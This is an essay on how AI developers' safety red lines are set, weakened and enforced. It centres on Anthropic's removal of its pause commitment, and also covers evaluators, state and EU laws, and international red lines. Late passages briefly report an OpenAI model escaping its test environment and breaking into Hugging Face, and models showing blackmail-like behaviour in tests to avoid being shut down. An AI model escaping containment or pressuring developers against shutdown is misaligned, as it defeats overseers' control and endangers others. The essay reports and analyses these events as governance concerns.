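He first claims that the early commitments were guesses, written by people who asked what would make the risk low but not whether a company could achieve it. The 2023 policy partly supports him, since it described its ideas about the higher levels as so speculative that the final version would probably look very different. But it applied that warning to the definitions of those levels, not to the pause. Uncertainty about which safeguards a future model will need is a good reason to revise the list of safeguards, but a weaker reason to drop the promise to wait for them.

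Karnofsky also says he already thought it unachievable to protect a model from hostile states if very powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the goal anyway, expecting people to "figure something out", so experience did not simply expose a mistake in this part of the policy. He sees no plausible way to reach such security within about two years except by pausing development or restricting it so heavily that the effect would be similar. The safeguards were therefore out of reach for a company that kept developing AI at full speed, which is the situation the pause was meant to address.

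The second premise is that a line with ruinous consequences distorts the judgment of whoever has to say whether a model has crossed it. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. A small calculation shows why the pressure exists. Suppose a company puts the probability that its model has crossed a line at *p*. Declaring the crossing costs *C*, and concealing it costs *R* if the model really has crossed and the truth comes out. A company that considers only its own interests will declare a crossing when

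*p* > *C*/*R*

If *R* is $10 billion and the required response is a set of filters costing $100 million, the company declares once it is 1% sure. If the response is a pause costing $8 billion, it waits until it is 80% sure. The policy may tell the company to act on any serious doubt, but in the second case the company has an incentive to wait.

Anthropic's record fits this premise fairly well. Under the old policy, it asked only the five staff who had given the inconvenient answer about Claude Opus 4.6 to reconsider. In November 2026, when crossing a threshold no longer required a pause, it declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. But by then an outside review and a share sale had also given it reasons to be frank. Some of the pressure evidently remained after the reform, because in April Anthropic set aside the literal wording of its threshold for novel weapons, and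 in August its public report left out how close it was to the research threshold.

In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, a commenter called aysja drew a different lesson. She argued that if the prospect of a pause tempts a company to understate the danger, that casts doubt on its ability to govern itself, and removing the pause leaves it free to deploy unsafe models. Karnofsky replied that he was describing ordinary psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, and not a failure of governance. His reply answers an accusation of bad faith, but it doesn't show that dropping the pause was the best remedy. Anthropic could instead have kept the pause and given the decision to somebody who wouldn't be hurt by it. Karnofsky favors moving slowly on outside review because there are few suitable reviewers and an unreasonable one could do a lot of damage. He agrees that the level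 at which version 3.0 requires a review should ideally be lower.

Karnofsky's third premise concerns the "grey zone", his term for the long period in which a company can show neither that its model is safe nor that it is dangerous. In his example, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months after activating its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, even after a well-funded randomised trial. The original idea relied on a single red line that would come early enough to prevent serious harm but late enough to convince governments. He now thinks such a line was never likely to exist.

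The grey zone is real and is probably his strongest point, but Anthropic had anticipated it. In a footnote to its 2025 policy, the company predicted a "substantial period" in which it could not rule out the risk even though models were not demonstrably close to the threshold, and the policy called for adopting the safeguards anyway. The grey zone undermines the hope that a pause would alarm everyone else, but it doesn't make the model any safer. Aysja argued that if nobody can measure the risk, no company knows whether it is acting safely, which is a reason for more caution.

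The last premise is that pausing alone does little good. Karnofsky expects that in today's politics it would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" while rivals found it easier to recruit and raise money. The delay might also be short. If a company is *g* months ahead of a rival and pauses for *t* months while the rival carries on at the same speed, the world's most advanced AI is delayed by only the smaller of *g* and *t*. With a three-month lead, a two-year pause would delay it by only three months, after which the rival would be ahead.

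That calculation leaves out the danger from the company's own models, which the company had treated in the 2023 footnote as its responsibility whatever others did. It also leaves out how a pause might persuade others. Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have pushed others to act together. Karnofsky accepts that a lone pause could be right in some circumstances, and says he has described them in a private document that he may adapt for publication. If he published a cryptographic hash of the document now, readers could later check whether he had changed it.

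### What readers were led to believe

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the old policy. He also says that almost no critic wants the company to pause merely because it once said it would. He objects that people relied on the promise, and that Anthropic has to bear the consequences of breaking it even if breaking it was right. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, similarly thinks the old policy was unworkable and should never have been published.

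Much of the dispute concerns a 2023 exchange. A critic wrote that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the sentence in bold. His post *RSPs are pauses done right* described such policies as commitments to stop scaling at set capability levels and resume only after meeting safety targets. In 2026 he said he had been explaining where the lines were and had not promised they would stay there. He added that he had always thought the plan depended on regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely.

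Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user it will never share private messages, then uses a clause that lets it change its privacy policy and shares them all. The comparison seems fair for this exchange, because the critic had asked what Anthropic would actually do. Habryka also says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself bound so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

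Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving this impression. He says he has seen few specifics about who promised what and who made important plans because of it. Private conversations are hard to check, but the bold sentence and the statement for the British government are public and came from Anthropic, so readers had good reason to believe them. In an earlier post, *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, Mowshowitz had even suggested "Conditional Pause Commitments" as an alternative name for RSPs.

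Karnofsky's account of the original purpose is better supported. He says the policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out rules that governments could adopt, and build agreement about the risks, and that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who was also developing the idea, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary action wasn't enough and that regulation was the realistic approach to a large risk. But a company is committed to the wording of its promise, and readers can't be expected to infer a private understanding that the most prominent sentence wasn't the main point.

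A harsher view is that a commitment dropped once it becomes hard to keep was never a commitment. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never believed in the policy at all and had been right to call it empty. Others saw a pattern, because Anthropic employees had earlier told people that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and it later did.

The policy had some force, so calling it empty goes too far. Karnofsky credits it with making several departments cooperate on filters against biological and chemical misuse, which he thinks Anthropic would not otherwise have made so robust. Changing the policy also took him a year, from February 2025, so the company could not drop it quickly. The record suggests that the policy held Anthropic to measures it could take while still competing. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before anything tested whether it would accept a long one.

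Karnofsky's broader reply is that people should judge a revision on its merits, without presuming that any loosening is bad. He worries that if every change looks dishonourable, companies will keep rules that don't work, or follow them literally while ignoring their purpose. This is reasonable advice about policy, but part of the value of a promise is that other people can plan around it without reassessing its merits each year. They lose that benefit when a company asks them to reassess.

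Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. They consider three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and later used its escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little risk even when that was false. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and offered something in exchange, which is the option they prefer. They value the Risk Reports especially because these also cover some models the company uses only internally.

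Williams and Freund also have reservations. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and some may copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting. Williams and Freund also argue that if, as the company reasons, no developer can practically be careful alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone. It could also have made more promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

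### Escape clauses

The old promise always had an escape clause. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) suggested including one so that cautious developers wouldn't slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead. Later versions of the clause differ greatly in what a company has to admit when it invokes it.

| Policy | What lets the company relax its safeguards | What it must do then |
|---|---|---|
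| METR's proposal, 2023 | Others' progress is unacceptably dangerous, and the company has exhausted other ways of preventing it | Tell its staff, board and government that its own scaling is no longer safe, and seek immediate limits on everyone |
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and, as far as possible, make the case publicly |
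| Anthropic, 2025 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards | Announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise |
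| Anthropic, 2026 | No special event; the strongest safeguards are recommendations | Explain the decision in a Risk Report, with board and trust approval if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks |

METR's wording is the most demanding, because a company would have to say that it was doing something unsafe. OpenAI's clause requires a company to say nearly the opposite, that the change makes little difference to the overall risk. Karnofsky would now tone down METR's language, since a company in the grey zone couldn't honestly say that the danger was immediate.

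The argument that a developer adds little to existing risk has a well-known weakness, which is that every developer can make it. Suppose each of five developers independently creates a 1% chance of catastrophe. Each can argue that its own contribution is minor because the other four already create a risk of almost 4%. If all five go ahead, the total risk is 4.9%. The 2023 footnote was meant to rule out this reasoning, but Anthropic's 2025 clause explicitly relied on it. The 2026 policy also allows it, but requires the company to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small.

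The larger change in 2026 was to the default. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. With perfect information, the two rules might often lead to the same decision. But Karnofsky says it is very hard for Anthropic to know what its competitors are doing. When it doesn't know, it now keeps the weaker safeguards, whereas under the old rule it would have kept the strong ones.

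Some readers asked why Anthropic didn't keep the old text and use the escape clause when needed. Karnofsky answers that staff would have had two incompatible plans, and that using the clause would have taught other companies that they can scrap such commitments without causing alarm. He may be right about the reaction, but using the clause would have helped prevent goalpost shifting. The old line would have stayed in print, and Anthropic would have had to say that a model had reached it and that the company was going ahead anyway.

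### A test for revisions

Two questions follow from the definition of goalpost shifting: did the author change the red line before knowing the result, and has the author published the verdict under the old wording? Outsiders can rarely see what a company knew or why it acted, so it also helps to ask whether the change goes against the author's interest and who approved it.

The question about interest is useful because honest and self-serving authors should make different changes. Suppose an honest author loosens a line in half of revisions and tightens it in the other half, while a self-serving author always loosens it. One loosening then doubles the odds that the author is self-serving, and five in a row multiply them by 32. A defender could reply that the early lines were mostly too strict. If that means honest authors would loosen them 80% of the time, five loosenings in a row only triple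 the odds. Under either assumption, a single tightening would rule out the self-serving author in this example, who always loosens.

Approval of a change matters most when it comes from someone who could lose because of it. When Marcus and Brundage reworded the tenth task in their bet, both had to agree, even though they wanted opposite results. Anthropic, by contrast, has never needed an opponent's consent to change its policy.

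Two of Anthropic's smaller edits show how the test works. A May 2025 footnote excluded more kinds of insider from the company's ASL-3 security standard, and an April 2026 clause let an expected doubling of AI progress count towards its research threshold.

| Question | Insider exclusion, May 2025 | "Observe or expect", April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result? | Only just; days before the standard first applied | Apparently; four months before Anthropic privately estimated that it was close to the line |
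| Against its interest? | No, it made the standard easier to meet | Yes, it could trigger the threshold sooner |
| Verdict under the old wording? | Not published | Partly; in November Anthropic said it was relying on expected progress, not observed progress |
| Who approved it? | The board, after consulting the trust | The board, after consulting the trust |

The insider edit does badly as a correction, and it looks more important than a footnote usually is. Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider as anyone who has continuing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, regardless of skill. The company argued that its biological threshold didn't call for protection against such people, which may be correct. But Karnofsky writes that some people had thought Anthropic was aiming to stop even technical staff with authorised access from stealing the weights,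 and that this goal was unrealistic in the time available. That suggests the company would have struggled to meet the earlier wording. If so, it should have said that it couldn't meet the old standard and explained why it thought the new one was enough.

The April edit does much better, although it partly restored something version 3.0 had removed, since the 2025 policy had already counted "projected" acceleration. The same update ruled out a looser reading of the threshold under which Anthropic might have crossed it earlier, so the update as a whole looks less contrary to Anthropic's interests than this clause does.

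Version 3.0's removal of the pause falls between them. Anthropic made the change before it declared that it had crossed any of the lines that would have required the stronger security. But according to Karnofsky, its leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing them within two years, and the company declared one of them met less than nine months after the change. The change clearly served Anthropic's commercial interest by removing what could have been the largest cost in the policy. A commenter noted that Karnofsky also stands to gain financially through his wife, who is one of the company's founders. That is a reason to want approval from someone with less at stake, though it doesn't refute his argument.

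Anthropic's change is better described as a retraction than a correction. A company corrects a red line when it learns that it drew the line in the wrong place, but Anthropic still recommends roughly the same strong security for every developer whose AI reaches that level. It kept most of its view of what safety requires and withdrew its promise to meet that standard even if other developers do not. Because it did so openly, the change was not goalpost shifting under the strict definition, but people who had relied on the promise were entitled to trust Anthropic's next one less.

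The old texts remain online, though Anthropic's list of versions has marked-up copies of the smaller updates after version 3.0 but not of 3.0 itself. A verdict under the old wording is missing. The 2025 policy estimated normal progress at about 35-fold a year, combining growth of 4.2 times in computing power, 2.8 times in the efficiency of algorithms and 3 times from improvements after training. It set the upper research line at two years of such progress in one year, or roughly a thousandfold. METR found that progress had doubled, but it used a later period as its baseline, so the finding doesn't show whether Anthropic has reached the old line. Anthropic could publish its own estimate on the old policy's scale and say whether its present security would have satisfied that policy.

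## What could hold a red line in place once a system has crossed it?

A red line is likely to hold only if whoever set it would lose more by reinterpreting it than by keeping it. That loss can come from the wording, if the limit is so plain that everyone would notice a new interpretation, or from other people, if they can object and impose a penalty. Military strategists were studying both long before AI companies published any thresholds.

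### Why plain limits last longer

The economist Thomas Schelling asked why armies trying to destroy each other still respected certain limits. Britain and Germany, for example, didn't use gas against each other's troops in the Second World War, although only the threat of retaliation enforced the treaty against it. The blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints passages from his book *Arms and Influence* (1966) in which Schelling argued that "no gas" worked because it was simple. A rule allowing gas only for defenders might have made more sense, but each side would have had to guess which version the other had in mind.

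He made the same argument about nuclear weapons in the Korean War. An army that allows itself one nuclear strike on a special target will soon find a second target that is almost as good. All-or-none limits have "a simplicity, a kind of virginity" that differences of degree lack. A plain limit can still be arbitrary, like a line of latitude, which has no military meaning but is on everybody's map.

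Most AI thresholds are matters of degree, such as whether a model gives "significant" help with a weapon. A doubled rate of progress is as conspicuous a threshold as the 38th parallel, but soldiers in Korea could find out which side of the parallel they were on, whereas METR, even with Anthropic's internal data, couldn't say for certain whether the company's progress had doubled. Anthropic's rule of waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones is closer to the kind of limit Schelling had in mind. AI developers also lack the threat of retaliation that kept gas off the battlefield. If one developer drops a safeguard, its rivals may drop theirs, but that hurts the public more than it hurts the developer.

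Limits of degree also invite what Schelling called salami tactics, which means breaking a rule in steps too small to be worth punishing. A developer could do this without meaning to. Seven releases, each 10% more capable than the last, would nearly double a system's capability, though no single release would seem to cross a line.

Events that nobody foresaw when making a commitment cause a different problem. Athenarium gives Schelling's example of the Berlin Wall. The West had promised to defend its part of the city, but it was unclear whether the promise required stopping the Soviet side from building a wall. The Soviets probably expected the West to interpret the promise leniently, and it did.

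It doesn't help much to ask whether a red line was sincere. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that nations sometimes bluff, but they also make threats sincerely and change their minds when the moment comes. Anthropic's promise to pause may well have been of the second kind.

The political scientists Dan Altman and Nicholas Miller applied Schelling's ideas to states that try to stop others from building nuclear weapons. They describe four weaknesses in red lines that a determined opponent can exploit, and all four have equivalents in AI.

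| Weakness | Nuclear example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary: nothing sets the limit apart from the points on either side | A cap on the level of uranium enrichment | A pass mark of 5% on a simulated cyberattack |
| Imprecise: people can disagree about what counts | Israel's promise not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East | "Significant" help with a biological weapon |
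| Unverifiable: outsiders can't see a violation | A ban on designing warheads | A limit on how much AI speeds up a company's research |
| Incomplete: another route to the same danger stays open | A ban on plutonium reprocessing that ignores uranium enrichment | A policy with no threshold for cybersecurity |

Israel's promise not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East depended on the meaning of "introduce". In November 1968, American officials negotiating a sale of fighter jets asked Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what the word meant. He took the view that a country had not introduced a weapon it had neither tested nor announced, which would allow Israel to build a bomb without breaking its promise.

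A precise line can fail in the opposite way, by seeming to permit whatever it leaves out. Carnegie Endowment (2012) criticised the American government for treating enrichment of uranium above 90% as the decisive sign that Iran was building a bomb, which implied that it would tolerate other work on weapons, such as designing and testing warheads. The government was also vague about its response, saying only that all options were on the table. A decade later the wording was even looser. Brewer and Miller, in *A Redline for Iran?*, quote an American envoy who said the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's programme got "too close for comfort". Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, thinks that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on setting a line and that such debates neglect the other side's goals. The same could happen with AI if people watch a model's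 test scores and pay less attention to what its developer plans to do with it.

### Syria, 2012–13

On 20 August 2012, President Obama told reporters that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" in Syria's civil war would be a red line for the United States and would change his calculus. *Crossing the Red Line*, an article in the Yale Journal of International Affairs, classes such threats as extended deterrence because they protect people outside the country that makes them. The United States would therefore bear the burden of enforcing the line, while Syrians would suffer most if it didn't.

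Obama had not said how much use would be too much, what proof he would need or what he would do. All three became issues within a year:

- In April 2013, American intelligence agencies concluded, with varying degrees of confidence, that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. The White House said it needed firmer proof.
- In June it said it was now confident and estimated that chemical attacks had killed 100 to 150 people. Its response was to promise the rebels more military support.
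- On 21 August, a sarin attack on the suburbs of Damascus killed more than 1,400 people by the American count. Other estimates were lower.
- Obama decided on air strikes but asked Congress to approve them first, and it looked likely to refuse.
- On 4 September he said, "I didn't set a red line. The world set a red line," referring to the treaty that bans chemical weapons.

Russia then proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons, and by mid-2014 about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country.

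Obama's original words were never in doubt, because they were on the White House website. The Syrian government tested the red line with small chemical attacks before a large one, and each time the American government decided again what the line required it to do. Obama later said that the world had set the red line. This was partly fair, since nearly every country had joined the treaty banning chemical weapons, but in August 2012 he had called it "a red line for us".

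The outcome was better than its reputation, because the threat of air strikes probably removed more chemical weapons than the strikes would have. But Syria did not give up all of them, and in April 2017 it used sarin again, killing dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Three days later, a different US president fired 59 missiles at a Syrian airbase.

AI thresholds have some of the same features. Small crossings are likely to come before large ones, and whoever declares a crossing also bears the burden of the response. But developers usually say in advance what the response will be.

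### Change logs and staff reports

The weakest protection for a red line is a public record of changes to it. The developer makes every decision, the evidence consists of the old and new texts, and the only penalty for an unjustified change is some embarrassment. Still, because Anthropic lists dated versions of its policy, anyone can find out about the footnote that excluded more insiders from its security standard.

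A policy's change log doesn't show when a company starts interpreting the same words differently. In an April 2026 report on one model, Anthropic set aside the literal meaning of its threshold for novel weapons. The policy's log didn't mention that threshold until late May, when the company revised the text to "better track the threat model of concern".

A waiting period would make a log more useful. Schelling recommended a similar rule for people who have trouble keeping their resolutions, requiring them to give notice before a relapse so that they have time to reconsider. If a weaker threshold took effect only 60 days after publication, a developer couldn't loosen the old one the week before releasing a model that would have crossed it, and critics could object before the change took effect.

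Staff can notice things that a log doesn't record. In March 2026 Anthropic published an update to its rules on reporting breaches of the policy, which added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. An employee who thinks the company has quietly reinterpreted a threshold can now raise the concern without making a formal accusation, though the company still decides whether the employee is right.

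### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can contradict the company in public, using evidence that other outsiders don't have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team's six members can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

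Anthropic's lack of a veto is a limited concession because it can still redact the evidence, as it did in November. Readers can then learn that the evaluator disagrees with the company but be unable to judge who is right. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Without those rights, a heavily redacted report could look complete. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

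More worryingly, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, allowed companies to withdraw without METR announcing it. This probably made them more willing to take part, but it also means nobody can draw conclusions from a company's absence. If the companies with the worst results tend to leave, the published reports will make the industry look safer than it is.

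Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Full operational independence is hard to achieve, because evaluators can't do this work without access from the company. An evaluator that refuses payment, as METR does, has no fee to lose, but it may still fear losing access after a harsh report.

There is some evidence that outside review changes what companies write. METR criticised Anthropic's first Risk Report and couldn't force the company to change it, but Anthropic prepared changes anyway, and METR took them into account in a second published review.

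Auditors need claims they can test as well as access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits before there is anything to audit. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly verify or falsify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's books against accounting rules, but an AI evaluator mostly has to offer a judgment, and the company can reply with a different one.

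### Trustees

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power than an evaluator because it elects most of the company's board. Since 29 April 2026 it has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic chooses, and the company has to brief it regularly. These review powers limit the company's freedom to pick a sympathetic reviewer or avoid a review.

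The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and would lose no money in a pause, so they are well placed to make decisions that the company's leaders would find painful. But the policy only requires the board to consult them before changing a threshold. If they objected, their main recourse would be to replace directors, which is slow and drastic. They also rely on the company for much of their information, and the public can't make them act. By the time of the August Risk Report, they had not used their new power to demand a review.

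A stronger arrangement would require the trust's consent to any change that loosens a red line. The people approving the change would then have no commercial reason to want it.

### Investors and business partners

US securities law lets people who buy shares in a public offering sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or omission. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them, and a court can make the company produce internal documents. The usual legal protection for forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings. A company in Anthropic's position therefore has good reason not to tell investors that it is safely below a threshold when it privately estimates that it isn't.

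But securities law protects investors from false statements, so a company can avoid liability without protecting the public from a dangerous model. It can write that it has crossed a red line, that it might change its policy and that the consequences could be severe. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vague statements of good intentions, so a company takes on much less legal risk by saying "we take safety seriously" than by publishing a numerical threshold.

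A contract can hold a red line in place more firmly, because the other party may lose money if someone reinterprets its terms. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, had opposing interests in how AGI was defined, since Microsoft stood to lose rights once OpenAI reached it. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had at one point agreed to tie AGI to systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profit. That definition of intelligence was strange, but much easier to check than "most economically valuable work".

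Under the October 2025 terms, if the expert panel had found that OpenAI had reached AGI, OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would have lost access to confidential research methods. Microsoft would have kept its rights to models and products until 2032 either way.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 however far its technology advances, up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence still lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The companies avoided a dispute over what AGI means by making most of the money no longer depend on it.

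This was a sensible settlement for two businesses, but it would be a poor model for a safety threshold, because the parties to a contract can agree to delete any clause, and people who aren't parties have no say. A contract would protect the public better if the party contracting with the developer wanted the threshold to stay. An insurer might, for example, if it had promised to pay for the damage from an AI disaster and could cancel the policy when the developer weakened its safeguards.

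### What the law requires

Laws in California, New York and the European Union now give governments some power over developers' safety frameworks. California's SB 53 applies most fully to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code.

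| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| If a developer changes its framework | It must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change | Much the same | Signatories log how and why they changed it, and send the text to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
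| If a developer breaks its framework | The state attorney general can seek a penalty | The same | The AI Office can investigate, demand changes and fine breaches of the Act |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws punish a company for breaking its framework but not for weakening it. A developer that replaces a promise to pause with a promise to publish a report has to explain the change, but only the new promise is then enforceable. The code of practice is stricter because signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, though they define the levels of risk themselves.

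SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company is following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of the company's research. That statement would probably qualify for the exception because it matched the company's central estimate.

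The size of the fines matters. Suppose that responding properly to a crossed line would cost a developer *C*, that the fine for failing to respond is *F*, and that the chance of having to pay it is *q*. A company that considers only these costs will respond when

*qF* > *C*

Suppose a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion would lose $100 million in sales by delaying a system that has crossed a red line. A single California fine of $1 million, about ten minutes' revenue, would be too small to change its decision, even if the fine were certain. The maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, so a 7% chance of paying it would outweigh the lost sales, though regulators seldom impose the maximum. A public finding that the company broke its own safety rules could also cost it far more than the California fine, through lost customers and staff.

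A legal dispute has already arisen over the wording of one threshold. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own wrong goals. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

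OpenAI may have described its intention accurately, but it explained the narrower meaning only once a model had reached the threshold. Its explanation would settle the matter under a voluntary policy, but SB 53 lets the attorney general ask a court to decide. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general demanded that evidence be preserved after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Such a demand is far less than a penalty, but it stops a company from controlling the record of what happened.

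Enforcing companies' own promises gives them a reason to promise less. A precise threshold is easier to break than a vague one, so a careful lawyer will prefer the vague one. Governments could prevent this by requiring a minimum standard. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Act and SB 53 call for risk assessments but leave the methods largely undefined, and that the EU's code asks for "state of the art" methods when experts don't agree on what those are.

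The state laws may not last either. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Companies would find it harder to weaken a red line that governments had agreed on jointly. In September 2025, at the opening of the United Nations General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel Prize winners, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, verifiable limits for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". It left the choice of limits to governments, though its organisers suggested examples such as AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission.

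By early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments had not reached such an agreement, though they were talking about AI far more than before. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 speeches at that September's General Assembly mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

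The American government was the clearest obstacle. Trump told the General Assembly that his government opposed any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI and would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At the Security Council, his science adviser Michael Kratsios said that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The United States did make a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. The deal is useful but falls well short of a red line, because countries can share information about accidents without agreeing on what AI must never do.

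Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported on 24 November that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. Such a framework might not forbid anything, so countries could meet his deadline without meeting the one in the Global Call. The Global Call's target should count as missed if 2026 ends without an agreement on red lines, whatever countries achieve in 2027.

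Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, may have drawn the most specific line of any senior UN official. On 7 September he told the Human Rights Council that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. An OpenAI model had escaped two months earlier, and several companies had already reported blackmail-like behaviour in tests. So by Türk's standard, developers had already built AI that was too powerful. His line was plain enough to satisfy Schelling, since a system has either escaped or it hasn't, but nobody was appointed to rule on whether a system had crossed it, and nobody was required to act if one had.

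### Whether ignored lines do harm

Some people think drawing more lines like this is worse than drawing none. Each time a company or government ignores a red line, people learn to expect nothing from the next one. They may eventually treat even a deadly attack carried out with AI as just another crossing. Critics of nuclear red lines have made a similar complaint. The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* argues that constantly shifting lines seriously damage the credibility of those who set them.

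Schelling thought the decision not to use nuclear weapons in Korea set a precedent that made later use harder, and that each further year of restraint strengthened it. He also thought that if the United States had wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons later, it would have had a strong case for using them in Korea, even without a military need, to avoid setting that precedent. By the same logic, what AI developers do the first few times they reach their thresholds matters more than what they do later, because that is when everyone learns what a threshold means.

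A recorded breach is still evidence that a regulator or a court can use, as can a customer deciding which company to trust. Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in the filters meant to block dangerous requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. As a result, it raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Without a published standard, the gap might have looked like a technical fault of no interest to outsiders. Mowshowitz, who was at first sceptical of these reports, was grateful that Anthropic revealed so much more than it had to, including some alarming information.

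Both arguments seem right, but about different lines. People are right to trust a company's voluntary thresholds less when it has ignored some of them. The harm comes if they also stop expecting anything from limits that someone could enforce. It would help if everyone who published a red line also said who could object to a breach and what they could do about it, so that people could tell which lines they should expect to be kept.
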